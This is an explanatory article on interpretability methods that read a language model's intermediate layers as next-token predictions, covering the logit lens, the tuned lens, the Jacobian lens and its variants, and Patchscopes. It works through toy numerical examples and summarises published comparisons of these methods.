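# Reading the intermediate layers of language models, and what the size of a change in the readout means

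## How an intermediate layer can be read as a prediction

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Almost all current language models are transformers, which process the text in a stack of layers and produce the probabilities only at the top. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, want to know what the lower layers contribute. One method that takes little computation is to put the vector from a middle layer through the model's own output step, skipping the remaining layers. This produces a list of words with probabilities. Researchers compare such lists between layers, prompts, or two versions of a model, and draw conclusions from the differences. It is harder to determine how large a difference must be to mean anything, and the answer depends on how the lists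 are produced.

### From text to probabilities

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which can be whole words or fragments of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a chat model that splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. A transformer has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and an embedding matrix, which is a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. It looks up the vectors for the input tokens and from then on keeps one running vector at each token position.

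Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds something to it. The stream at any point is therefore just the token's embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far, and what one layer has written stays there unless a later layer removes it. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the current and earlier positions (never from later ones), and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, then works on each position separately. *Competition of Mechanisms*, a study of how models handle facts and counterfactuals, sets out the update in one line, which with $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$ reads

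$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell,$$

where $a_\ell$ is the output of attention and $m_\ell$ that of the MLP (*Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) leaves the position index implicit). For a sense of scale, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, work with Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model with 34 layers and 2,560 numbers in each vector.

After the last layer come three more operations. The final normalisation brings the vector to a standard size. In its simpler form, RMSNorm, it divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries; the older LayerNorm subtracts their mean first; and both usually multiply each entry by a learned factor. Next, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary token, turns the vector into scores. Each token's score, its logit, is the dot product of the vector with that token's row. Last, the softmax turns logits $z$ into probabilities:

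$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}.$$

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. The model computes a probability distribution at every position, so a twelve-token prompt yields twelve distributions. The model chooses the next token using the distribution at the last position.

### The logit lens

Nothing in those three operations is specific to the last layer. The logit lens applies them to the stream after any layer:

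$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

At the top layer, this gives the model's actual output. At lower layers it gives a provisional distribution, and the sequence of these distributions at one position can look much like a guess being revised. Northeastern University's tutorial *Week 1* illustrates this with the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", where the top word changes from "thing" to "jazz" to "horn" and finally to "trumpet". The entries are tokens, which are not always whole words. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran for philosophy students, one participant gave Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer's top token was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

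The method dates from 2020, when a blogger writing as nostalgebraist tried it on GPT-2, an OpenAI model. The largest version has 48 layers, vectors of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. GPT-2 uses a single matrix for both embedding and unembedding, as *VISIT* (2023) notes, with $W_U$ in one role and its transpose in the other. The same matrix can therefore translate vectors into tokens at both ends of the network, giving input tokens at the bottom and predictions at the top. nostalgebraist asked what it would give for the vectors in between.

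The first plots covered a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, with a column for each token and a row for every second layer. Each cell showed the highest-scoring token, coloured by its logit. The lowest rows were sometimes nonsense. Above them were words of roughly the right grammatical kind, and then guesses close to the final one, though some columns skipped a stage. After "an aut", the early guess was "oreceptor", which changed to the correct "oregressive" in later layers. After "model with 175", the early guess was "million" and the final guess was a comma, but the text has "billion". A second set of plots showed the rank of the model's final top token at each layer. For most tokens, it was near the top by the middle of the network.

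The input disappeared from the readout quickly, which nostalgebraist found odd. After the first layer, the readout was already closer to the final output than to the input, though one might expect a gradual shift from one to the other. One test sentence used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word appeared in the readout only in the last few layers, so the model must have carried the information through the earlier layers in a form that the lens did not display. Readers objected that the measure used, KL divergence (defined below), is not a true distance, and suggested comparing each layer with the input as well. That comparison showed a much smaller jump after the first layer, and the first "plasma" in the passage stayed high in the ranking for many layers.

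The post described the lens as one partial way of getting information out of the network, and said the vectors probably hold other information that no list of tokens would reveal. It also warned that looking only at the top guess oversimplifies the distribution, and that the lens shows the state after each layer but not how the layer produced it. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), researchers quickly adopted the method and applied it to many transformer architectures.

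### Why it works at all

Every layer's vector has the same width, as *The Latin Substrate* (2026) points out, so it can be multiplied by $W_U$ at any depth. The matching width guarantees only that the multiplication produces an output, which could be meaningless.

The better reason to read an intermediate layer as a prediction is that each layer adds its output to the stream. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) write the final vector as $h_\ell$ plus the sum of the later layers' contributions, and observe that the logit lens amounts to setting that sum to zero. So $p_\ell$ is usually read as the prediction the model would make if nothing more were added to the stream. *What do your logits know?* (2026) mentions this reading.

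Adding each layer's output to a running vector does not guarantee that the lens can read it either. nostalgebraist imagined a network that carries out exactly the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates its vectors at every layer. No information would be lost, but the lens would return nonsense. nostalgebraist suggested that real models do not do this because residual connections make leaving the vector unchanged the easy default, and because weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. This explanation is plausible but untested. Training does not directly optimise the middle layers to be readable through $W_U$, and in some models they mostly are not. Belrose and colleagues found the lens unreliable on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, which led them to develop a corrected version.

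The argument also takes for granted that there is one stream, and some recent models have several. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a design in which each position holds $n$ parallel vectors, stacked in a matrix $X_\ell$, with the update

$$X_{\ell+1} = B_\ell X_\ell + C_\ell F_\ell(A_\ell X_\ell).$$

Here $A_\ell$ merges the vectors into one input for the layer $F_\ell$, $C_\ell$ spreads the layer's output back over them, and $B_\ell$ mixes them. *Motif 3* (2026) uses a modified form with four streams. Such a model has no single $h_\ell$ to put into the formula, so an analyst has to decide how to merge the vectors before reading them.

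Picking one of the four streams would be risky. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026, *Ablate and Rescue*) trained a 781-million-parameter model of this kind, deleted two streams at a time and then restored one. With streams 0 and 1 deleted, restoring stream 0 undid on average 84% of the damage to the predictions, while restoring stream 1 undid only 59%. They add that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to such models.

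### A worked example

Suppose a toy model with invented numbers has a vocabulary of four tokens, vectors of two numbers and three layers, and that its prompt is "The capital of France is". The stream at the last position starts at the embedding (4, 0). Layer 1 adds (3, 1), layer 2 adds (−2, 4) and layer 3 adds (−3, 9), so the stream passes through (7, 1), (5, 5) and (2, 14). The root mean squares of these three vectors are 5, 5 and 10. Dividing each vector by its root mean square, and leaving out the learned factors, gives (1.4, 0.2), (1, 1) and (0.2, 1.4). The logits at each layer are the dot products of that layer's normalized vector with the rows of $W_U$.

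| | the | city | London | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row of $W_U$ | (3, 0) | (2, 2) | (0, 2.5) | (−1, 4.5) |
| Layer 1, logit | 4.2 | 3.2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Layer 1, probability | 0.713 | 0.262 | 0.018 | 0.006 |
| Layer 2, logit | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Layer 2, probability | 0.167 | 0.455 | 0.102 | 0.276 |
| Layer 3, logit | 0.6 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| Layer 3, probability | 0.004 | 0.049 | 0.066 | 0.882 |

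The layer 2 probability of 0.276, for example, is 33.1/120.0, where 120.0 is the sum of the exponentials of the four logits (20.1, 54.6, 12.2 and 33.1). The top token changes from "the" to "city" to "Paris" across the layers.

Because the stream is a sum, the final logit of "Paris" can also be split into parts. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) uses this decomposition to trace a prediction back to the layers that produced it. With the final scale of 10 held fixed, the embedding contributes −0.4, layer 1 contributes 0.15, layer 2 contributes 2.0 and layer 3 contributes 4.35, for a total of 6.1.

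The normalisation changes the probabilities considerably. Without it, the layer 1 logits of "the" and "city" would be 21 and 16, and "the" would have a probability of 0.993 instead of the 0.713 in the table. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) justifies keeping the step on the grounds that training fitted $W_U$ to normalised vectors. Papers differ in whether they normalise and where in a layer they take the reading, so two papers can both report "the logit lens at layer 20" and mean different numbers. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) multiplies the unnormalised stream by the unembedding and cites nostalgebraist as precedent, although the 2020 plots used vectors after layer normalisation, without its learned factors. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) normalises and takes readings at two points in each layer, before attention and before the MLP.

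### Measures of a readout

A distribution over 50,000 tokens is too large to inspect in full, so analysts summarize it as a single number. Some of these numbers describe a target token, which the analyst picks in advance. In the example, this is "Paris".

A token's rank is its position when all tokens are sorted from highest to lowest logit, starting at 1. Its log-odds are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the token's probability. They are zero when $p$ is one half and have no upper or lower limit. The logit difference between two tokens is the logit of the first minus the logit of the second, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

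Entropy and KL divergence are computed over the whole vocabulary. Entropy, $-\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v)$, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely (1.39 for four tokens). The KL divergence of a distribution $q$ from a reference $p$ is $\sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes the result. Below, the reference is the final layer's distribution.

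| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of "Paris" | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Log-odds of "Paris" | −5.03 | −0.96 | 2.01 |
| Logit difference, "Paris" minus "London" | −1.0 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Entropy | 0.70 | 1.25 | 0.46 |
| KL divergence from the final layer | 4.32 | 0.87 | 0 |

Entropy goes up before it comes down, while everything else moves steadily towards its final value.

### Two versions of one model

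We can use the same numbers to compare models as well as layers. Fine-tuning means training an existing model, called the base model, further on a chosen dataset, for instance to make it answer as a chat assistant. Belrose and colleagues use the base model LLaMA 13B and Vicuna 13B, a chat model that its developers made by fine-tuning LLaMA 13B.

Changing every weight takes a lot of computing resources, so many people use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction to it, $W' = W + BA$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. For a square matrix of width 2,560 and a correction of rank 8, that means training 40,960 numbers instead of about 6.6 million. The user chooses which parts of the model to correct, and if these don't include the unembedding or the final normalisation, the base and fine-tuned models have the same logit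 lens. Any difference between their readouts at a given layer and position then comes from the residual stream.

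## Correcting the readout for changes between layers

At every layer, nostalgebraist's imagined network turns its vectors away from the directions that $W_U$ expects, and real models can do this in part. The residual stream has no built-in axes, as Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026). A layer can represent a concept along any direction that suits the layers that use it next, and only the last few layers have to line up with the unembedding.

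The toy model from the previous section shows how badly this can distort a readout. Its final normalised vector was (0.2, 1.4), which gave "Paris" a probability of 0.882. Suppose a middle layer of another model with the same unembedding already holds that information, but turned by a quarter circle, as (1.4, −0.2). The logit lens now gives "the" a probability of 0.850 and "Paris" 0.001. Multiplying the vector by

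$$\begin{pmatrix}0 & -1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

before the unembedding turns it back and restores the 0.882. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both supply a matrix like this for each layer. They get it in different ways, and the readouts can disagree as a result.

### Drift, bias and failure

Belrose and colleagues measured how far the layers move apart. For each layer of Pythia 12B, an open model, they computed the covariance matrix of the stream, which records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. They compared the matrices $A$ and $B$ of two layers by cosine similarity, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers:

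$$\frac{\langle A,B\rangle_F}{\|A\|_F\,\|B\|_F}.$$

The further apart two layers were, the less similar their matrices were. The final layer's matrix often differed sharply from those of earlier layers, which is a problem for the logit lens because training fitted $W_U$ to the final layer.

This smooth drift became visible only after they removed two coordinates. Layer 4 of Pythia 12B gives these coordinates values so large that they dominate the covariance. Outliers like these can also disturb a readout through the normalisation. For example, if a vector has 2,560 entries, one of size 500 and the rest of size 1, its root mean square is 9.9. The normalisation then shrinks every ordinary entry, and its contribution to the logits, about tenfold. If a later layer removes the outlier, the readouts before and after can look very different even though the rest of the vector hasn't changed.

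The logit lens sets the later layers' contributions to zero, which causes another problem because those contributions need not average to zero. If the later layers add roughly the same large vector on every prompt, the network can come to depend on it. The lens omits that vector, so it passes $W_U$ an input unlike any in training.

One result is that the logit lens is biased towards certain tokens. Belrose and colleagues averaged the final layer's probability for each token $v$ over a large amount of text to get $p(v)$, did the same with the logit lens at layer $\ell$ to get $q_\ell(v)$, and measured the KL divergence of $q_\ell$ from $p$ in bits. For GPT-Neo-2.7B it was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. At 4 bits, the lens underestimates the average probability of a typical predicted token by a factor of $2^4 = 16$, and at 5 bits by a factor of 32. For comparison, they found a divergence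 of 0.0068 bits, which is a factor of 1.005, for the final outputs of Pythia 160M against those of Pythia 12B, a model 75 times larger.

A bias of this size weakens the view that the layers are revising a guess. If the lens gives a token too low a probability at every middle layer, the token's probability will rise towards the top on almost any prompt, and the rise will reflect the lens more than the prompt. Belrose and colleagues point out that someone who knew the direction of the bias could bet against the middle layers and profit on average, which should be impossible if each layer were updating a belief in response to evidence.

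The logit lens gives almost no useful information on some models. With BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token rather than a prediction of the next one. In 2021, nostalgebraist found that the lens also failed on the GPT-Neo family and tried running the intermediate vector through the model's last layer before the unembedding, which only partly helped. Belrose and colleagues show an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which even this extended version gives no interpretable prediction before layer 21.

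### The tuned lens

The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer. A constant vector $b_\ell$ takes the place of the zero and stands in for what the later layers add on average. A square matrix $A_\ell$ handles the drift by mapping layer $\ell$'s coordinates to those of the final layer. The model's own normalisation and unembedding then do the rest:

$$p_\ell^{\text{tuned}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

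Belrose and colleagues call the pair $(A_\ell, b_\ell)$ a translator. It defines an affine map, which multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant. For the largest GPT-2, whose vectors have 1,600 numbers, $A_\ell$ has 2.56 million entries, while a separate unembedding would have about 80 million for each layer. Belrose and colleagues also trained new unembeddings, which needed more steps and larger batches than the translators and often predicted worse.

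To train a translator, they run text through the frozen model and record the stream at layer $\ell$ and the final distribution. They then adjust $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the KL divergence of the lens's distribution from the final one, averaged over the text. The target is the model's own output because a translator trained on the actual next word could learn things about language that the model had missed, and its readout would no longer describe the model. Training starts from the logit lens, with $A_\ell$ set to the identity matrix and $b_\ell$ to zero, and runs for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million in all.

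They tested the tuned lens on 16.4 million other tokens, mainly by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the actual next token. A uniform guess among ten tokens has a perplexity of 10. On the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth and varied less between independently trained models. On BLOOM 560M, it did better than the logit lens whether or not the readout included the model's last layer. The bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B also fell substantially.

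A translator trained for one layer usually works on neighbouring layers at a small cost. The cost rises as the covariance matrices of the two layers diverge, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between similarity and cost. This is decent evidence that the translators are undoing the drift and not some unrelated defect. (Translators also transfer from a base model to its fine-tuned version, which matters later for comparing the two.)

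A trained map can also pick up features that correlate with the output but that the model doesn't use, so low perplexity alone is weak evidence that the lens and the model use the same features. Belrose and colleagues therefore searched, one at a time, for the directions in the stream whose removal changes the tuned lens's output most, and deleted the same directions from the stream inside the running model. The directions that mattered most to the lens tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output too. They also set a stricter standard, which is that a change to the stream that doubles the lens's probability for "dog", for example, should change the model's output in a similar way. They conclude that the lens and the model use similar features. This doesn't establish that the lens at layer 20 shows what layer 20 is computing, because a direction can matter to both outputs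 while the word the lens attaches to it describes a later stage of the computation.

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) supports correcting the readout, though not for every kind of input. Oskin trained models built from units that take bounded values, so that a person can interpret each unit separately. In the middle layers, applying the raw unembedding to what a unit adds to the stream gives no intelligible result. A tuned lens for each layer reveals the computation behind a completion several layers earlier than the logit lens does. Even in the corrected coordinates, only about half of the feed-forward operands decode to a recognisable category of words. Oskin finds that the rest are abstract concepts. Because the middle layers carry these concepts in a form that matches no vocabulary item, no change of coordinates can make them decode to words.

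The tuned lens hardly helps with images. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) studied language models that take an image as a row of patches, each converted into a vector that enters the stream like a word. They used GPT-5 to judge whether any of a lens's top five words described the patch or the image around it. Averaged over 15 models and all layers, the logit lens produced such a word for 24% of patches, and a tuned lens did no better. Their own method compares the patch's vector with vectors stored from several layers for words in about three million image captions. It produced such a word for 68% of patches, so most patches did hold something that words can describe.

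The gap probably arises because both the logit lens and the tuned lens predict the next token. On a patch where the caption method found "couch", the logit lens gave "potato", a sensible continuation but a poor description of the patch. Fitting the lens more closely to the model's output doesn't fix this and may make it worse.

### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues obtain the matrix differently. They ask how a slight change to the vector at layer $\ell$ would affect the model's later output, and they don't train anything to match an output.

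Suppose we add a small vector $\delta$ to the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The remaining layers pass the change upwards, and because later positions attend to earlier ones, it reaches the top layer $L$ at position $t$ and at every later position $t'$. For a small $\delta$, the effect there is approximately linear:

$$\Delta h_{L,t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta.$$

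The matrix on the right is a Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$-th number at the top changes with the $j$-th number below.

A Jacobian from one prompt mixes two things: what a direction generally leads the model to produce, and what this particular prompt does with it. In a question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, more "spider" in the stream should make "8" more likely. In other texts it should mostly make talk of spiders more likely. To keep the general part, Gurnee and colleagues average over positions and over a corpus of ordinary text,

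$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

and then apply the average to the whole vector, followed by the usual output step:

$$p_\ell^{J} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The logit lens is the special case $J_\ell = I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The additive structure of the stream explains when that is good enough. At a single position, the top vector is $h_\ell$ plus the outputs $F_k$ of the later layers, so

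$$\frac{\partial h_{L,t}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} = I + \sum_{k>\ell}\frac{\partial F_k}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}.$$

The logit lens keeps $I$ and drops the sum. The sum has few terms near the top of the model, where the two lenses agree closely, and many terms further down, where their readouts diverge.

Fitting the lens takes no labels or training, but it does take a fair amount of computation. A backward pass gives the derivatives of one entry of the vector at the top of the model with respect to everything below it, so each prompt needs one forward pass and as many backward passes as the vector has entries. For a model with vectors of 2,560 numbers and the paper's 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, this comes to 2.56 million backward passes, which software can run in batches. Most of this computation improves the lens only modestly, and ten prompts were enough for the J-lens to beat both older lenses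 on the paper's tests. One fit covers all layers of a model, and each reading afterwards takes a single matrix product.

Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the released code departs slightly from the formula by summing over the later positions $t'$ instead of averaging. If all prompts have the same length and every pair of positions counts equally, the sum and the average differ only by a constant factor, which the final normalisation removes. The code also skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, where the statistics are unusual. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Anthropic model behind most of the results, Gurnee and colleagues stop at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise. Two groups that both report using "the J-lens" may therefore have used slightly different matrices.

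The readouts often show something other than the next word. In one experiment, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the top J-lens token at a range of layers was "orange". In the last layers, it was "edly", the rest of the word.

With the model's depth rescaled to run from 0 to 100, the readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. Coherent content appears from about layer 38, and the readouts switch to the upcoming token at about layer 92.

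Even in the middle layers, a readout covers little of the vector. Gurnee and colleagues approximated the stream by a combination of the J-lens's token directions, using as many as were active at a time (typically about 25). The combination explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. The J-lens has one direction per vocabulary token, so a concept without a single-token name can appear only in pieces. "Prompt injection", for instance, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the analyst has to notice that they belong together.

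### Does the tuned lens skip to the answer?

Gurnee and colleagues object to the tuned lens because its training favours whatever predicts the final output, including early hints about what kind of word the answer will be. If the stream at layer 40 shows that the answer will be a colour, for example, the lens predicts the output better by ranking the most likely colour first. Any intermediate concept that the model uses to reach its answer then ranks lower.

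They compared the J-lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens on Sonnet 4.5. For a prompt that leads to "red" by way of "Mars", the top J-lens tokens were "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but meaningless fragments such as "vah" below layer 58. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards. On a protein sequence, the tuned lens gave the next letter, while the J-lens showed concepts related to the protein. Concepts missing from the tuned lens's top tokens sometimes appeared at lower ranks, as "Mars" did.

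For a larger test they wrote six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that neither appears in the prompt nor matches the predicted next token. The sets cover:

- factual questions in two steps
- passages that evoke an unnamed concept
- questions in languages other than English
- arithmetic with several operations
- rhyming couplets
- misspelled words

A lens recovers the concept at $k$ if the concept is among the lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer, and the score combines the recovery rates over a range of $k$. The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on the two-step questions and the evoked concepts and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens scored lowest and recovered almost nothing on the evoked concepts and the couplets. In those two sets the readout position comes just before a full stop or a line break, so predicting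 the next token does not reveal the concept.

The test's design largely determines its outcome, because it excludes every concept that matches the output, and the tuned lens is optimised to match the output. The order reverses when the lenses are scored on agreement with the final distribution. The tuned lens is then best at every depth, and the J-lens is worst through most of the network, behind even the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a feature of their method. The results suggest that the tuned lens and the J-lens measure different things, and that the tuned lens is a poor choice for finding intermediate steps.

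The interventions are better evidence that the model uses the J-lens directions. On the two-step questions, deleting the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as deleting the logit lens or tuned lens direction for the same word. Swapping one concept for another along J-lens directions also flipped the answer more often, in models of three sizes. A lens built from effects on the output has an advantage in this comparison, but it isn't guaranteed to do better, because it averages those effects over ordinary text rather than the test questions.

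The directions from the two older lenses worked less well in these experiments, but they did work, and Gurnee and colleagues themselves call the logit lens very useful in practice. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far when it describes the older lenses as largely not useful for interventions.

In the same comparison, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity below about layer 33, and without the constant $b_\ell$ the tuned lens gave nearly the same distributions as the logit lens. The constant is the same for every input, so at those depths the tuned lens predicted better by adding a fixed preference for some tokens. The standard recipe starts translators at the identity, so training may have changed these matrices very little. If the same holds in other models, though, low perplexity in the early layers is not evidence that the lens has decoded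 anything from them.

### What the averaged Jacobian approximates

The J-lens applies a matrix of slopes for small changes to a whole vector, which is not small, and it's fair to ask what the product means. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, treat the average of the present and future top-layer vectors as a function $f(h)$ of the vector $h$ at layer $\ell$. Near the average vector $\mu$, with slope $J$,

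$$f(h) \approx f(\mu) + J(h-\mu) = Jh + \big(f(\mu) - J\mu\big).$$

The J-lens keeps $Jh$ and drops the bracketed term, a constant that plays the same role as $b_\ell$ in the tuned lens. This helps explain why the J-lens predicts the output so badly but still picks out what is particular to a prompt.

The more interesting question is how an average of local slopes relates to the best straight-line fit over all inputs. In one dimension the argument is short. Let $h$ have the probability density $\pi(h)$. Integration by parts gives

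$$\mathbb{E}[f'(h)] = -\mathbb{E}\big[f(h)\,s(h)\big],\qquad s(h)=\frac{d}{dh}\ln \pi(h),$$

provided that $f$ grows slowly enough for the boundary terms to vanish. If $h$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then $s(h) = -(h-\mu)/\sigma^2$, and the right-hand side becomes $\mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)/\sigma^2$. That is the slope of the least-squares line. The same holds with matrices in many dimensions, so for Gaussian vectors the averaged Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear prediction of the future top-layer vectors.

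Take $f(h)=h^3$ as an example. For a Gaussian $h$ with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative is $3\,\mathbb{E}[h^2]=3$, and the least-squares slope is also $\mathbb{E}[h^4]/\mathbb{E}[h^2]=3$. If $h$ is instead 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average derivative is still 3 but the least-squares slope is 1. The average derivative and the least-squares slope differ when the distribution is far from Gaussian, and there is a separate error because a straight line cannot match a curve exactly. On Qwen3-8B, an open model, Yan and colleagues found that both errors are smaller in layers closer to the top. They give this as the reason the J-lens fails in early layers.

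This result equates an average of derivatives with a regression only because the derivation treats the top-layer vectors as depending on $h$ alone. In a transformer they also depend on the vectors at other positions, which vary together with $h$. Suppose that the top value is $h + c$, where $c$ comes from elsewhere in the prompt and is on average $2h$. A line fitted to the data has slope 3, but the derivative with respect to $h$, which the J-lens averages, is 1. So the causal J-lens and the correlational tuned lens still differ even for Gaussian vectors, and the size of the difference depends on how much of what a vector seems to predict comes from other positions.

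Averaging also loses information, because a direction's effects cancel out if it makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and less likely in the other half. The J-lens may therefore miss a concept that the model uses differently in every context, even if the model relies on it heavily. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite a result by Ostrow and colleagues that the J-lens preferentially finds directions whose effects grow across layers and stay consistent across positions and contexts. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) checks predictions about these properties on a transformer and on a Bayes filter, a procedure that updates probabilities for a hidden state as evidence arrives.

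The positions don't contribute equally either. Yan and colleagues computed the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair of positions and found that a small share of pairs accounts for most of the total. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or its neighbours. Others involve a few positions that influence much of the later text or depend on much of the earlier text.

Yan and colleagues then rebuilt the lens from only the largest pairs. On the same six kinds of task, they counted the cells in the grid of layers and positions where the intermediate concept ranked in the top ten. The average count was 18.7 with all pairs, 22.1 with the largest fifth, and 16.5 with the largest hundredth. The filter did not raise the count for the two-step questions. Yan and colleagues describe the work as still in progress.

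### The noisy early layers

Gurnee and colleagues leave open why the readout gives only noise in the first third of the model. The early layers may hold nothing that the model could put into words, or they may hold it in a form that the averaged Jacobian can't decode.

*R-lens*, a post on the Alignment Forum, supports the second explanation. Its method keeps the J-lens formula but changes the backward pass, on the theory that errors build up as derivatives pass back through many layers. It treats the divisor in each normalisation as a constant, replaces the curved activation function in the MLP with a straight line through the current value, and splits the credit evenly where the MLP multiplies two quantities. The result is no longer a true derivative, so we need separate evidence that the lens's directions matter.

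The gains in the early layers are large in the examples given. At the word "sushi", in a question about the capital of the country where it originated, "Japan" surfaced at layer 2 with the R-lens and at layer 14 with the J-lens. The early readout may be a simple association and not yet a step towards an answer, but it is still readable content in a layer where the J-lens showed none. At the misspelling "aganst", "against" ranked first at layer 4, and the J-lens never showed it at that position. As separate evidence, the post reports a test on 30 two-step questions in which the directions for intermediate concepts were deleted. Accuracy fell more with R-lens directions than with J-lens or logit lens directions on nearly all the models tested, though two smaller models were exceptions when the deletion covered only the first half of the layers.

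Model size seems to affect how well these lenses work. The R-lens had no advantage over the J-lens on the smallest models, and its lead was widest on the largest, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters). *J-Lens*, a post on LessWrong, reports a failed replication of the J-lens on GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large production models and say they don't know whether smaller ones have the same structure. Before using the J-lens on a small open model, it makes sense to check that the lens recovers known intermediate concepts there.

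The J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey uses the same kind of modified backward pass and also deals with the uneven positions. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe the procedure. It sorts the vectors at each layer into eight clusters of similar ones and averages the Jacobian within each cluster, which gives eight matrices $J_{\ell,1},\dots,J_{\ell,8}$. It then combines them with weights that can be negative:

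$$J_\ell^{++}=\sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i}.$$

The weights are fitted on questions with a known intermediate step. For example, when the question is how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the lens should show the heart. Clusters with incoherent readouts get small or negative weights. The result is again one matrix per layer, and a reading takes no more computation than before. However, the J++-lens depends on labelled questions. Because it is partly fitted to reveal intermediate steps, its success at revealing them counts as evidence only on questions of a different kind from those used to fit it. Petrowitsch and colleagues applied it to a different kind of problem, reading the differences between two models. It helped with differences in weights and gave mixed results with differences in activations.

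### Patchscopes

Every lens so far returns a list of single tokens. Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead uses the model to generate a text description of the vector. An analyst runs a prompt and copies the vector $v$ from some layer and position. The analyst then runs a second prompt designed to elicit a description, for example a few words, each written twice, followed by a placeholder, and overwrites the stream at the placeholder with $v$. The model continues as usual, and the text it produces is the readout. If the analyst inserts $v$ after the last layer, only the output step remains, and the method reduces to the logit lens.

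The analyst has to choose the layer for the insertion, the wording of the second prompt, and a scale $\alpha$, so that the stream at the placeholder becomes $\alpha v$. In models that normalise the stream before each step, the attention step right after the insertion receives $\mathrm{norm}(\alpha v)$, which is the same for every positive $\alpha$, so its output $a$ does not depend on the scale. Later steps do depend on it, because the stream is then $\alpha v + a$.

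If $\alpha$ is very small, the outputs of the later layers swamp $v$, and the model answers from the second prompt alone. If $\alpha$ is very large, the later layers add too little to change the stream's direction. The stream at the placeholder still points along $v$ after the last layer, and the prediction at that position is just the logit lens readout of $v$. The useful range lies in between, where the later layers can process $v$ without swamping it.

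For a vector $v$ copied from an ordinary run and reinserted at a similar depth, $\alpha = 1$ is a natural choice. The typical length of the stream differs between layers, so for a distant layer it makes more sense to rescale $v$ to the typical length there. A difference between two models' vectors has no typical length, so the choice of scale affects the result much more. In either case, a description that appears at only one scale is weak evidence.

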